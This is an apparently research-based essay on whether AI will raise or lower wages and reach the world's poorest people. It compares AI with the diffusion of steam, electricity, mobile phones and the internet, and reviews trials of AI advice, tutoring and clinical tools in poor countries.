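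Whether wages rise depends largely on whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them. If a clinic provides both diagnoses and injections, and AI can only diagnose, then cheaper diagnosis brings in more patients and makes nurses more valuable. If AI and robots can do everything the staff do, the clinic has no need to pay a nurse more than it would cost to have machines do the same work.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose 100 people work with a fixed amount of land, and output is

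Y = (L + M)^0.7 × N^0.3

where L is the number of people, M is the number of machines that can each do everything a person does, and N is the land. At first there are no machines, workers receive 70 percent of output and landowners receive 30 percent. Then investors add 900 machines. Output rises about fivefold, but each person's wage falls by half, because ten times as many workers now share the same land. The people's share of income drops from 70 percent to 7 percent. If land were not scarce and output simply equaled L + M, output would rise tenfold and wages would stay exactly where they were. In both versions, growth does nothing for people who live only by their work.

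The published models differ mainly in how much work remains for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) surveys this research and describes scenarios by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh assume that jobs break down into tasks of varying complexity, and that machines take over the simpler ones first. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If automation is slow enough, investment keeps creating enough demand for the remaining human tasks, and wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation gets too far ahead of investment.

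Restrepo's model goes further and assumes that, with enough computing power, machines can do all the work that growth depends on. People may still have jobs, but a wage can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of income approaches zero. In an older, more hopeful model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, new technology can create new tasks for people as well as remove old ones. This has happened many times before, but it depends on people being better than machines at some of the new tasks. We can't tell from these models whether that will stay true.

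Early evidence on how AI affects workers is mixed. One of the studies Ruan reviews found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours hardly changed in the first years. Research on earlier AI linked it to job growth in Europe, concentrated among higher-skilled workers, and to job losses in parts of the United States. These studies cover systems that did only some of a worker's tasks, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them.

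Many of the poorest people farm their own land or run tiny businesses, so they have no employer who could replace them with AI. AI might even raise their incomes directly, for instance by giving them better advice about crops. But poor families have often escaped poverty when someone found a better job in a factory or a city. The main risk to the poorest is that AI could erode the advantage that cheap labor gives poor countries, leaving fewer of these jobs.

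Growth would still make it cheaper to protect people. In the model with 900 machines, a tax of 7 percent of the new output would replace everything the workers had lost. But a government would have to collect the tax and pay it out. If the machines and their owners were in another country, the workers' own government would have nothing to tax.

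## Did earlier general-purpose technologies reach the poor?

Poor people can gain from a new technology by using it themselves, or because it makes goods cheaper or their work more valuable, even if they neither own the machines nor tax the people who do. The record of earlier general-purpose technologies is mixed. New technologies now reach poor countries soon after rich ones, but poor people often use them very little, and using them doesn't always make people better off.

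*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the label and gave these technologies three defining properties: industries across most of the economy use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they make invention in other industries more productive. For example, the electric motor let factory owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft driven by one steam engine. Much of a general-purpose technology's value therefore comes from what other people build around it, and firms have little reason to build for customers who have no money. Steam power, electricity and the internet clearly qualify. The mobile phone belongs in the comparison because so many businesses now depend on it, though it is arguably just one use of the microchip.

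For each technology, we need to know when it arrived where poor people live, how much they used it, and whether it improved their lives. A power line may pass a village where no household is connected to it, and households that do connect may not become better off.

### Arrival and use over two centuries

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how widely and heavily the country uses the technology after that. The technologies range from the mule spindle (1779), which spun cotton, to the internet (1983). The data count either equipment, such as computers, or output, such as tons of steel.

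Few countries recorded when their first tractor or telephone arrived, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from how use grew afterwards. Without the adjustments for income and country-wide trends, their curve is:

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. Comin and Mestieri assume that b and c are the same in every country, and estimate them mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. They calculate the intensity of use from the remaining term, a, which is specific to each country and technology.

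Suppose b is 0 and c is 1, so use is proportional to the years since arrival. Over the next ten years, use will grow by 20 percent in a country that got the technology 50 years ago and will double in a country that got it 10 years ago. We can therefore infer the arrival date from how quickly percentage growth is slowing. If two countries got the technology in the same year but one uses twice as much of it, use grows by the same percentage in both, and the gap between their levels of use is the difference in intensity.

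Comin and Mestieri dropped about a third of the estimates because they were implausible or imprecise. The table gives average results for some of the technologies. The intensity figures are averages across all countries with usable estimates, given as percentages of the Western level.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
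| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and they shrank fastest in poorer countries. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. But the gap in how intensively countries used these technologies widened. Non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, compared with a fitted figure of only about 24 percent for a technology from 1983. Comin and Mestieri give 47 percent as the non-Western average for all 25 technologies,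 but that average seems to include the Western countries. Without them it would be about 36 percent.

The average Western income was 1.9 times the average non-Western income in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To estimate how much of the widening could be explained by technology, Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model in which a country's productivity depends on which technologies it has and how intensively it uses them. The model produces about 75 percent of the actual widening. Differences in adoption lags account for half of the nineteenth-century increase in the gap, and differences in intensity account for the rest. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries catch up, but the growing difference in intensity more than offset this. If relative intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000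 would have been about the same as in 1820.

Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity of use diverged. Bad roads, scarce credit or a corrupt government could hold down both income and the use of technology, so a program that handed out more machines might not close the gap. The data are also national totals. A country can use a lot of electricity because of its mines and its capital city while most of its villages have none.

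*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies, including solar power and three generations of mobile network. The average adoption lag for 4G, the most recent of these, was only 2 years. Fink and colleagues report that developing countries have begun to catch up in intensity, reaching 135 percent of the rich-country level for 4G. But the mobile network data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they measure arrival much better than use. Average intensity was only 43 percent for cellphones and 44 percent for the internet.

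### Steam power and British wages

Britain got the first industrial technologies early because many of them were invented there, but British workers gained little for decades. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes the economic historian Robert Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

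*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that in Britain the profit rate doubled while wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen argues that new machinery made capital more valuable, so more of the nation's income went to its owners. They saved and invested much of it, which eventually raised wages too. Industrialization could therefore look good for workers if judged only by the end of the century, even though a person who started work in 1780 would have gained little from it by old age.

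Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but disputes that profits were the reason. He distinguishes between wages measured against the price of what workers make, which matter to the employer, and wages measured against the price of what workers buy. Suppose a weaver's pay rises by 40 percent, the price of cloth stays the same, and food and rent go up by 25 percent. The employer pays 40 percent more in terms of cloth, but the weaver can buy only 12 percent more. Crafts finds that wages measured against the price of workers' output grew about as fast as productivity, so labor's share of national income changed little. In the working paper version, he concludes that anyone seeking a historical case of labor-saving technology badly reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

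The result for workers was much the same under both accounts, but the remedies differ. If Allen is right, sharing profits more widely would have helped workers at the time, although it might have slowed the investment that raised wages later. If Crafts is right, cheaper food and housing would have helped them more.

Average wages also don't show what happened to the people at the bottom. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that the average real wage was flat between 1770 and 1840 while wages became more unequal, so some workers must have become poorer. The handloom weavers, whom power looms gradually replaced, are the best-known example.

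### Electricity

The International Energy Agency, the World Bank and other agencies estimated in their 2025 progress report that 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, about 85 percent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Many of these people live close to a power line. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) studied unconnected households within 600 meters of a transformer in 150 rural communities in western Kenya. In these communities, 94.5 percent of households had no connection.

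An electricity connection usually cost $398 in an area of Kenya where most people earned less than $1,000 a year. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned half of the communities to receive discounts, which households had eight weeks to accept. At full price, 1.3 percent of households connected, compared with 7.1 percent at $284, 23.7 percent at $171, and nearly all when the connection was free. The Kenyan government had expected far more people to pay $171, and later chose that price for a national program.

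The connections cost $1,226 each to build on average, although the cost would fall to about $739 if a whole community connected at once. Lee and colleagues used the prices people would pay to estimate that a connection was worth about $147 to the average household. Connecting a typical community of 85 households would therefore cost about $62,600 and provide benefits worth $12,400.

What people will pay depends on what they can afford, so this comparison might undervalue the connections. In a survey before the offers, 58 percent of households said they would pay $171 if they had no deadline, but only 27 percent said they would if they had to find the money within six weeks. Households with poor-quality walls and people without bank accounts were the most likely to change their answer. But even the answers given without a deadline imply an average value of about $447, which is less than the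 cost.

Someone who gives extra weight to the poor might still support the program. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, a benefit worth $147 to a person with $1,000 a year outweighs a $739 cost to a taxpayer with $20,000. But the government could instead give each of these households the $739, and most would probably prefer the cash.

Lee and colleagues surveyed the households again about 16 and 32 months after connection. Connected households spent about $2 a month on electricity and $1 less on kerosene. They were somewhat more likely to own a television or an iron, but most bought few appliances. The researchers detected no effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. People reported working more hours and being more satisfied with their lives, but only the effect on life satisfaction remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of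 outcomes tested. The average effect on the economic outcomes was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so a large gain is unlikely.

The main reason seems to be that people used so little power. By the second survey, newly connected households were using about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with about 190 for the average household in Nairobi. A connection is worth much more to people who can afford appliances. Lee and colleagues calculate its value at $98 to $293 for a household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a month, and $1,857 to $5,572 for one that uses 190.

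Other researchers have found much larger gains. Taryn Dinkelman's *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011) found that electricity substantially raised women's employment in rural South Africa within five years. She estimated the effect using the fact that power lines are cheaper to build on flat land. Lee and colleagues cite a study from the Philippines in which households' extra spending in a single year matched the cost of extending the grid. Lee and colleagues suspect that some of these results are too high. In Kenya, households that had electricity before the experiment also had more land and better houses, so simply comparing them with households without electricity would have overstated its effect.

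But the experiment was narrower than many of the other studies. Kenya's rural electrification agency had already connected many markets, schools and clinics, and the experiment compared households in places the grid had reached. It couldn't measure what a village gains when its clinic first gets a refrigerator or a mill opens nearby. It also followed households for less than three years after connection. *Electrification and development*, a review of the research, notes that some studies of long-run development report big gains, while some short-term studies of households report little or no benefit. The International Growth Centre's *What do we (not) know about the benefits of households' electrification?* considers only household connections, and concludes that they have no straightforward effect on development but can help in the right circumstances.

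### Mobile phones and mobile money

In the same Kenyan communities, 85 percent of households that had received no discount owned a mobile phone by the later surveys, but only 12 percent had grid electricity.

The best-known evidence that phones help poor people comes from fishing villages in Kerala, in southern India. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen followed fishermen and beach markets there between 1996 and 2001, while phone companies extended coverage along the coast one region at a time. Before phones, a fisherman usually landed his catch at his home beach without knowing how many others had done the same. On some mornings fishermen threw away sardines for lack of buyers, while buyers a few miles up the coast couldn't find enough. With a phone, a fisherman could call several markets from his boat and sail to the one with the best price.

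Because coverage reached the regions at different times, Jensen could compare markets that had phones with markets still without them. Soon after phones arrived, prices on different beaches moved close together, and waste fell from 5 to 8 percent of the catch to almost nothing. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent on average. Consumers paid about 4 percent less for sardines, so even people who had never used a phone gained. But the phones solved an unusually simple problem. The fish spoiled within hours, fishermen could reach several markets by boat, and they lacked only information. A farmer with no road to the next market would gain much less from knowing its prices.

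Phones also gave many poor people a way to store and send money. Before 2007, a worker in Nairobi who wanted to help relatives in a distant village often had to carry the money home or give it to a bus driver. That year, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and can then send the money by text message to someone who collects it from another agent. Within about seven years, nearly every Kenyan household included at least one user.

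William Jack and Tavneet Suri, in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), found that households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7 percent after a setback such as an illness, while users' consumption didn't fall. Users could get help quickly from more people. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack compared households that gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few. By 2014 the first group was consuming more, especially the households headed by women. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty, partly because some women moved from farming into small businesses.

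Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere dispute this estimate in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* (2019). They object that many small businesses fail and leave their owners in debt, that a new trader often takes customers from an equally poor one, and that M-Pesa's fees move money from poor communities to shareholders. M-Pesa agents also chose where to open, and may have chosen places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack found no sign of this when they checked earlier trends, but such checks are less reliable than random assignment.

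The objection about displaced traders is weaker if they lived nearby than if they lived elsewhere, because nearby traders' losses would have lowered average consumption in the same areas. Suri and Jack's headline figure is the number of households that crossed a poverty line, so it can't show whether M-Pesa helped the very poorest, who have little money to send and may not know anyone who could send them some.

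### The internet

*Facts and Figures 2025*, a report by the UN's International Telecommunication Union, estimated that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not. In high-income countries 94 percent of people used the internet, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. Most people who are offline live within range of mobile internet. They may lack a suitable phone, money for data or the ability to read, and some see no use for the internet.

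Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), studied what happened when undersea cables brought faster connections to 12 African countries. They compared employment changes among people near the main land cables, who could benefit as soon as an undersea cable reached the coast, with changes among people farther away, who could not. Employment rose substantially in the better-connected places, with little sign that jobs had moved there from elsewhere. Most of the extra jobs were in skilled occupations, but workers with less education also gained. More companies started up in the connected places, and companies' exports and productivity grew more there. Less-educated workers could benefit without being online themselves if a local company hired them because it could now find customers abroad.

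The land cables mostly follow roads and railways between towns, so this study provides little evidence about remote villages. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2020), by World Bank and industry researchers, provides more. It combined maps of network coverage in Nigeria with repeated surveys of the same households. Consumption rose and extreme poverty fell after coverage arrived, mainly in rural areas and partly because more women found work. Neither study was a randomized experiment. Companies build networks where they expect customers, and researchers can adjust for many differences between places but can't be sure they have found them all.

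### Why did some technologies reach poor people faster?

The Kenyan villages provide the cleanest comparison, because the same households chose phones and went without electricity. A phone was much cheaper than a $398 electricity connection, and people could buy airtime in tiny amounts whenever they had money. Phones also needed less infrastructure. One mast can serve thousands of people, and someone without electricity can charge a phone at a shop or a neighbor's house. Electricity requires poles, a separate wire to each home, and appliances, and a household has to pay for most of this before it gets much benefit.

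Phones were also useful to people with little schooling, since anybody who can speak can make a call. Reading matters more online, which may partly explain why so many people within range of a signal don't use the internet. But ease of use isn't enough to make a technology spread. Electric light requires no schooling to use, yet most of the Kenyan households still used kerosene.

Competition probably helped make phones cheap in many countries, but M-Pesa reached nearly every Kenyan household under a single dominant company, Safaricom. It may matter more whether a company makes or loses money on each additional poor customer. Safaricom earned a fee whenever someone sent money. Kenya Power, the national electricity company, said each rural connection cost it $1,435, but it had to sell them for $398. When the government refused to let it double the price in 2013, Kenya Power announced that it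 would stop supplying most rural connections. It resumed only after the government agreed to cover the loss.

Public money can bring an expensive technology to people whom no company would choose to serve. In the United States, only about one farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, but nearly all did by the late 1950s, after the federal government had made low-interest loans to rural cooperatives. The free connections in Kenya also reached almost everyone who was offered one, but they didn't include appliances, which American farmers were much better able to buy than Kenyan farmers were.

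A few cases can't establish which of these features matters most. Phones were cheap, needed little other infrastructure and were easy to use, so we can't tell how they would have spread with only one of those advantages. British workers in the age of steam don't fit the pattern, because they never had to buy the technology. Steam affected them through their wages and the price of food, and its effect depended on how scarce their labor was and who owned the machines.

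The evidence that phones reached more poor people than electricity did is much better than the evidence that phones helped them more. Ownership is easy to count. But to estimate the benefits of phones, Jensen, and Suri and Jack, had to rely on when and where companies had introduced services for their own reasons, while Lee and colleagues assigned electricity connections at random. A study comparing connected households in Kenya with their neighbors would have made electricity look like a great success.

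## Is AI reaching the poorest people, and does it help them?

AI reached poorer countries much faster than steam power, electricity or the internet did. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in late 2022. But very few of the world's poorest people use AI themselves. Trials in poor countries have found benefits, mostly for people who already have a phone, a business, some land or a place in school. Nobody appears to have measured what AI has done for people in extreme poverty.

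### Who uses AI?

Published figures on AI use measure different things. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools in each of 147 economies. It starts from anonymous data on the use of Microsoft's products and adjusts for differences in the devices people own. The measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

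Microsoft (2026) estimated that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 15.4 percent in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 figures in the table come from Microsoft's January 2026 edition.

| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
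| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

During 2025, AI adoption grew by about 8 percent of its starting level in both the North and the South. Microsoft described adoption in the North as growing nearly twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. The South began to fall behind proportionally only in early 2026, and only slightly.

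The World Bank separates the poorest countries in the Global South from the middle-income ones. In its figures for April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 percent in the richer middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in the poorer ones and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. These estimates come from web traffic and probably overstate use in rich countries, where one person may connect from several devices. They also understate use in China.

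These figures also leave out everybody who is offline. Only 23 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so the World Bank's figure implies that about one person in 600 there was using ChatGPT, compared with nearly one in four in high-income countries. The gap is about 36-fold among internet users and about 150-fold across the whole population. Use has grown since April 2025, but it would have to grow enormously in the poorest countries to narrow the gap much.

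Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, measures each country's use of Claude per person by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. It found that a country with 1 percent more income per person tends to have 0.7 percent more use per person. On that pattern, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, argues from Anthropic's data that the pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If so, income is a poor predictor of which of those countries will take up AI.

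Surveys of businesses show a smaller gap. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States. But the World Bank's surveys covered only registered firms with at least five workers, which excluded people such as roadside vegetable sellers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of all workers are self-employed.

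### What a national average hides

Suppose 30 percent of the better-off half of a country use AI and nobody in the poorer half does. The national figure is 15 percent, about the same as Microsoft's figure for the Global South. If use doubles among the better-off half, the national figure rises to 30 percent, but still nobody in the poorer half uses AI.

None of these measures records what users earn. Fan and Nguyen (2026), two economists writing for the International Monetary Fund, came closer by looking at occupations. They used Anthropic's data to estimate how much labor cost AI saves in each country, and found that virtually all of the savings in developing economies come from a small group of professional jobs. Their method is biased toward those jobs, because it gives more weight to an hour saved for a lawyer than to an hour saved for a market trader. It also covers only Claude. Even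 so, the result is what we would expect if AI were reaching offices in capital cities and few other places.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. Also, 89 percent of ten-year-olds there could not read and understand a simple text. A written chatbot would be of little use to most of those children, even if the phone and data were free.

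Language also affects AI use. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages appear little in AI training text. More than three-quarters of the low-income and lower-middle-income governments in a World Bank survey named weak support for local languages as a barrier to using AI in public services.

Developers can overcome some barriers to access by offering AI through basic phones. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. PROMPTS, a Kenyan service for new and expectant mothers, answers questions in Swahili by text message and has enrolled more than 3 million people. Because basic phones have already reached most poor households in Kenya, services like these are more likely than a chatbot app to reach the poorest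 people. But enrollment figures don't show how many users are poor.

### When people use AI themselves

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative trial of AI advice in a poor country. The five-month trial randomly gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 percent better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

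Both groups had the same adviser, and the difference seems to come from how they used it. The World Bank explains that weaker owners tended to adopt generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while stronger owners kept asking until they got advice that did. A shopkeeper with thin margins may lose money if she cuts her prices on a chatbot's advice, and it takes some business sense to notice that beforehand.

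Whether the adviser's effects are good overall depends on the moral standard. Suppose it raises one owner's profit from $300 to $345 a month and lowers another's from $60 to about $55. Someone who judges by aggregate gains would approve, because combined profit rises by $40, but someone who judges by the worst-off would not. A prioritarian who treated income as well-being would approve with a γ of 1 and object with a γ of 2. Even the weaker owners in this trial were probably not among the poorest Kenyans, since they all had a business and a way to use WhatsApp.

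Tutoring has produced more encouraging results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone and colleagues tested a six-week after-school program in Nigeria, in which secondary school students practiced English with an AI model under a teacher's guidance. Students randomly assigned a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students without one. Gains were largest among girls and among students who had started with better marks. In a randomized trial in Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months with Rori, which teaches mathematics by text message, raised scores by about a year's worth of learning. Rori costs about $5 per student.

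The World Bank equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, so six weeks of tutoring in Nigeria would be worth about a year of learning. That is a smaller gain than it sounds, because it reflects how little students learn in an ordinary year as much as how well AI teaches. The type of tutor also matters. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with a standard chatbot did better while they had it, but after losing access they did worse than students who had never had one. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided this problem.

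All of these students were in school, and the Nigerian ones were in senior secondary school, which many of the poorest children never reach. The trial of PROMPTS, which covered 40 Kenyan health facilities, probably came closer to the very poor. Women with access to the service knew more and sought care more often than women without it, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were healthier.

Advice for farmers has reached the most people. Ama Krushi, a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that has since been renamed, now has more than 7 million users. A randomized evaluation in 2025 found that it improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times its cost. The service can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer per year, which would put the benefit at roughly $1.35 to $2.25. That is an excellent use of public money, but it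 would raise an income of $1,000 a year by only about 0.2 percent. Odisha also launched the service in 2018 and added AI later, so some of the benefit comes from ordinary recorded advice.

Some claimed gains are much larger. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbors who didn't. But the users chose to sign up, and the World Bank warns that they may already have been better managers or had more money for fertilizer. The Kenyan electricity experiment showed that such comparisons can be badly misleading.

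### When a teacher, nurse or forecaster uses AI

A person can benefit from AI without using it, if a nurse uses it to catch a mistake or a government uses it to predict a flood. This looks more promising for the poorest than using AI directly, because they don't need a device, a connection or the ability to read.

Monsoon forecasts provide some of the best evidence. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana would learn in advance when the rains were likely to start. Farmers who got better news than they had expected spent more on their crops, and those who got worse news planted less. The World Bank reports that some farmers increased their spending by as much as a third, others saved up to $560, and the benefits were more than half as large as those of big irrigation schemes. The trial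 measured the value of knowing when the rains will come, so the result should apply to any equally accurate forecast. AI makes such forecasts much cheaper, because a trained weather model can run on a laptop. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

The direct gains from a forecast go to people who have land to farm. Landless laborers, who are often poorer, could gain when farmers expand and hire more workers, but they could lose work when a forecast of late rains leads farmers to plant less. A study that surveyed only farmers would not measure these effects.

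Teachers in Sierra Leone have found AI cheaper and more useful than searching the web. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), Björkegren and colleagues analyzed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers sent to a chatbot over 17 months. A typical web page used about 3,000 times as much mobile data as a chatbot's answer, which matters when teachers pay for data themselves. Other teachers, who didn't know which answers came from AI, rated the chatbot's as more relevant, helpful and correct. This is good evidence that the tool suited the teachers, but the researchers did not test whether students learned more.

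*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during visits and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who later reviewed a sample of records. But there was no clear difference in how many patients said they had recovered. The study also wasn't independent of OpenAI, which helped run it. Penda Health, which owns the clinics, charges for care, so people who couldn't afford a visit could not benefit.

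Other projects have increased how much care people get. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images raised the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40 percent. In Sierra Leone, a tool that helps officials decide where to send medicines increased access to essential drugs by 19 percent. The Sierra Leone result is especially relevant to the poorest, because a remote clinic can benefit from better deliveries even if it has no computer.

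Such results are rare. In March 2026, Sautmann and Weinert screened more than 280,000 research papers for the World Bank and found 9,762 on health services that use AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline health workers with real staff and patients in a poor setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health, the care they received or costs.

AI tools that work in one place can fail in another. A system in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical records in rich countries. Patients who have to pay for each test could be worse off if their nurse follows its recommendations. An eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. When researchers in Bangladesh used AI and mobile phone records to choose poor households for cash transfers,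 the system identified them less accurately than traditional methods did. Such mistakes directly harm the worst-off, because a poor family wrongly classed as comfortable gets no money.

### Could AI take away the advantage of cheap labor?

AI could also hurt poor people who never come across it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that it could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from world trade over the past half century. Many of those countries grew by using low-wage workers to make goods that require a lot of labor, and selling them abroad. If machines can do the work for less, buyers have little reason to pay people in those countries to do it.

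A country can lose in this way even if all its workers keep their jobs. Suppose it sells foreign banks a million hours of telephone support a year at $10 an hour and spends the $10 million on imported medicines. If competition from AI pushes the price down to $4, the country can buy only $4 million worth of medicines for the same work, and the banks save the other $6 million. Korinek and Stiglitz add that new technology may reduce demand for some raw materials, which many poor countries export, and that markets for digital products tend to reward a few dominant firms, mostly in rich countries.

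The world as a whole would still be richer, so the winners could compensate the losers and have money left over. But the losers' government couldn't tax winners who live abroad.

The evidence so far is mixed on how AI affects jobs in developing countries. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to these countries through one major online freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations AI can most easily replace, and hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers. Across 84 economies, however, ChatGPT's arrival clearly reduced job postings in high-income countries but had no statistically significant effect elsewhere. Some studies find that AI increases outsourcing because it makes the workers more productive and therefore worth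 hiring.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A freelance platform sells small, separate tasks such as translating a page, which a customer can hand over to AI in an afternoon. A bank with a thousand call-center staff has contracts and customers who prefer to talk to a person, so it will change more slowly. The Philippines still has about 1.3 million workers in call centers and other outsourced services. Job postings are also weak evidence about people who already have jobs, and they miss informal work almost entirely. So the platform data may be an early sign of a larger change, or may reflect only the work that was easiest to replace.

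AI directly threatens relatively few jobs in poor countries for now. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It also estimates that AI could make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs. But the jobs at risk contribute disproportionately to economic growth. In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services contributed only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

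Hardly anyone in those jobs is among the world's poorest. A call-center worker who loses her job may still have a higher income than a subsistence farmer. The poorest would be affected indirectly if she stopped sending money to her parents' village or could no longer pay someone to look after her children. The poorest would also lose the chance for their own children to escape poverty through such jobs.

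Factories have offered that way out to far more people than call centers have, and chatbots can't do manual work such as sewing. The World Bank expects low wages to matter less as robots become able to do more complex tasks. In its moderate scenario, AI could do or assist with the work in 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If AI also spreads to manual work, the figure is above 50 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is much more worrying if manual work is affected, because garment workers come from poorer families than call-center staff do.

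Poor countries could also fall further behind rich ones and still gain. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for this decade, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. The increase is three times as large in advanced economies, but someone who judges by the worst-off would welcome this outcome if the extra growth reached poor households. Korinek and Stiglitz warn of a worse outcome, in which poor countries lose in absolute terms.

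### What would it take to measure the effect on extreme poverty?

Most trials recruit people through a phone, a school or a clinic, which leaves out many of the poorest. Those that do include very poor people usually report one average for all participants. They also tend to measure test scores, errors or harvests, and few follow people long enough to see whether they eat better or earn more.

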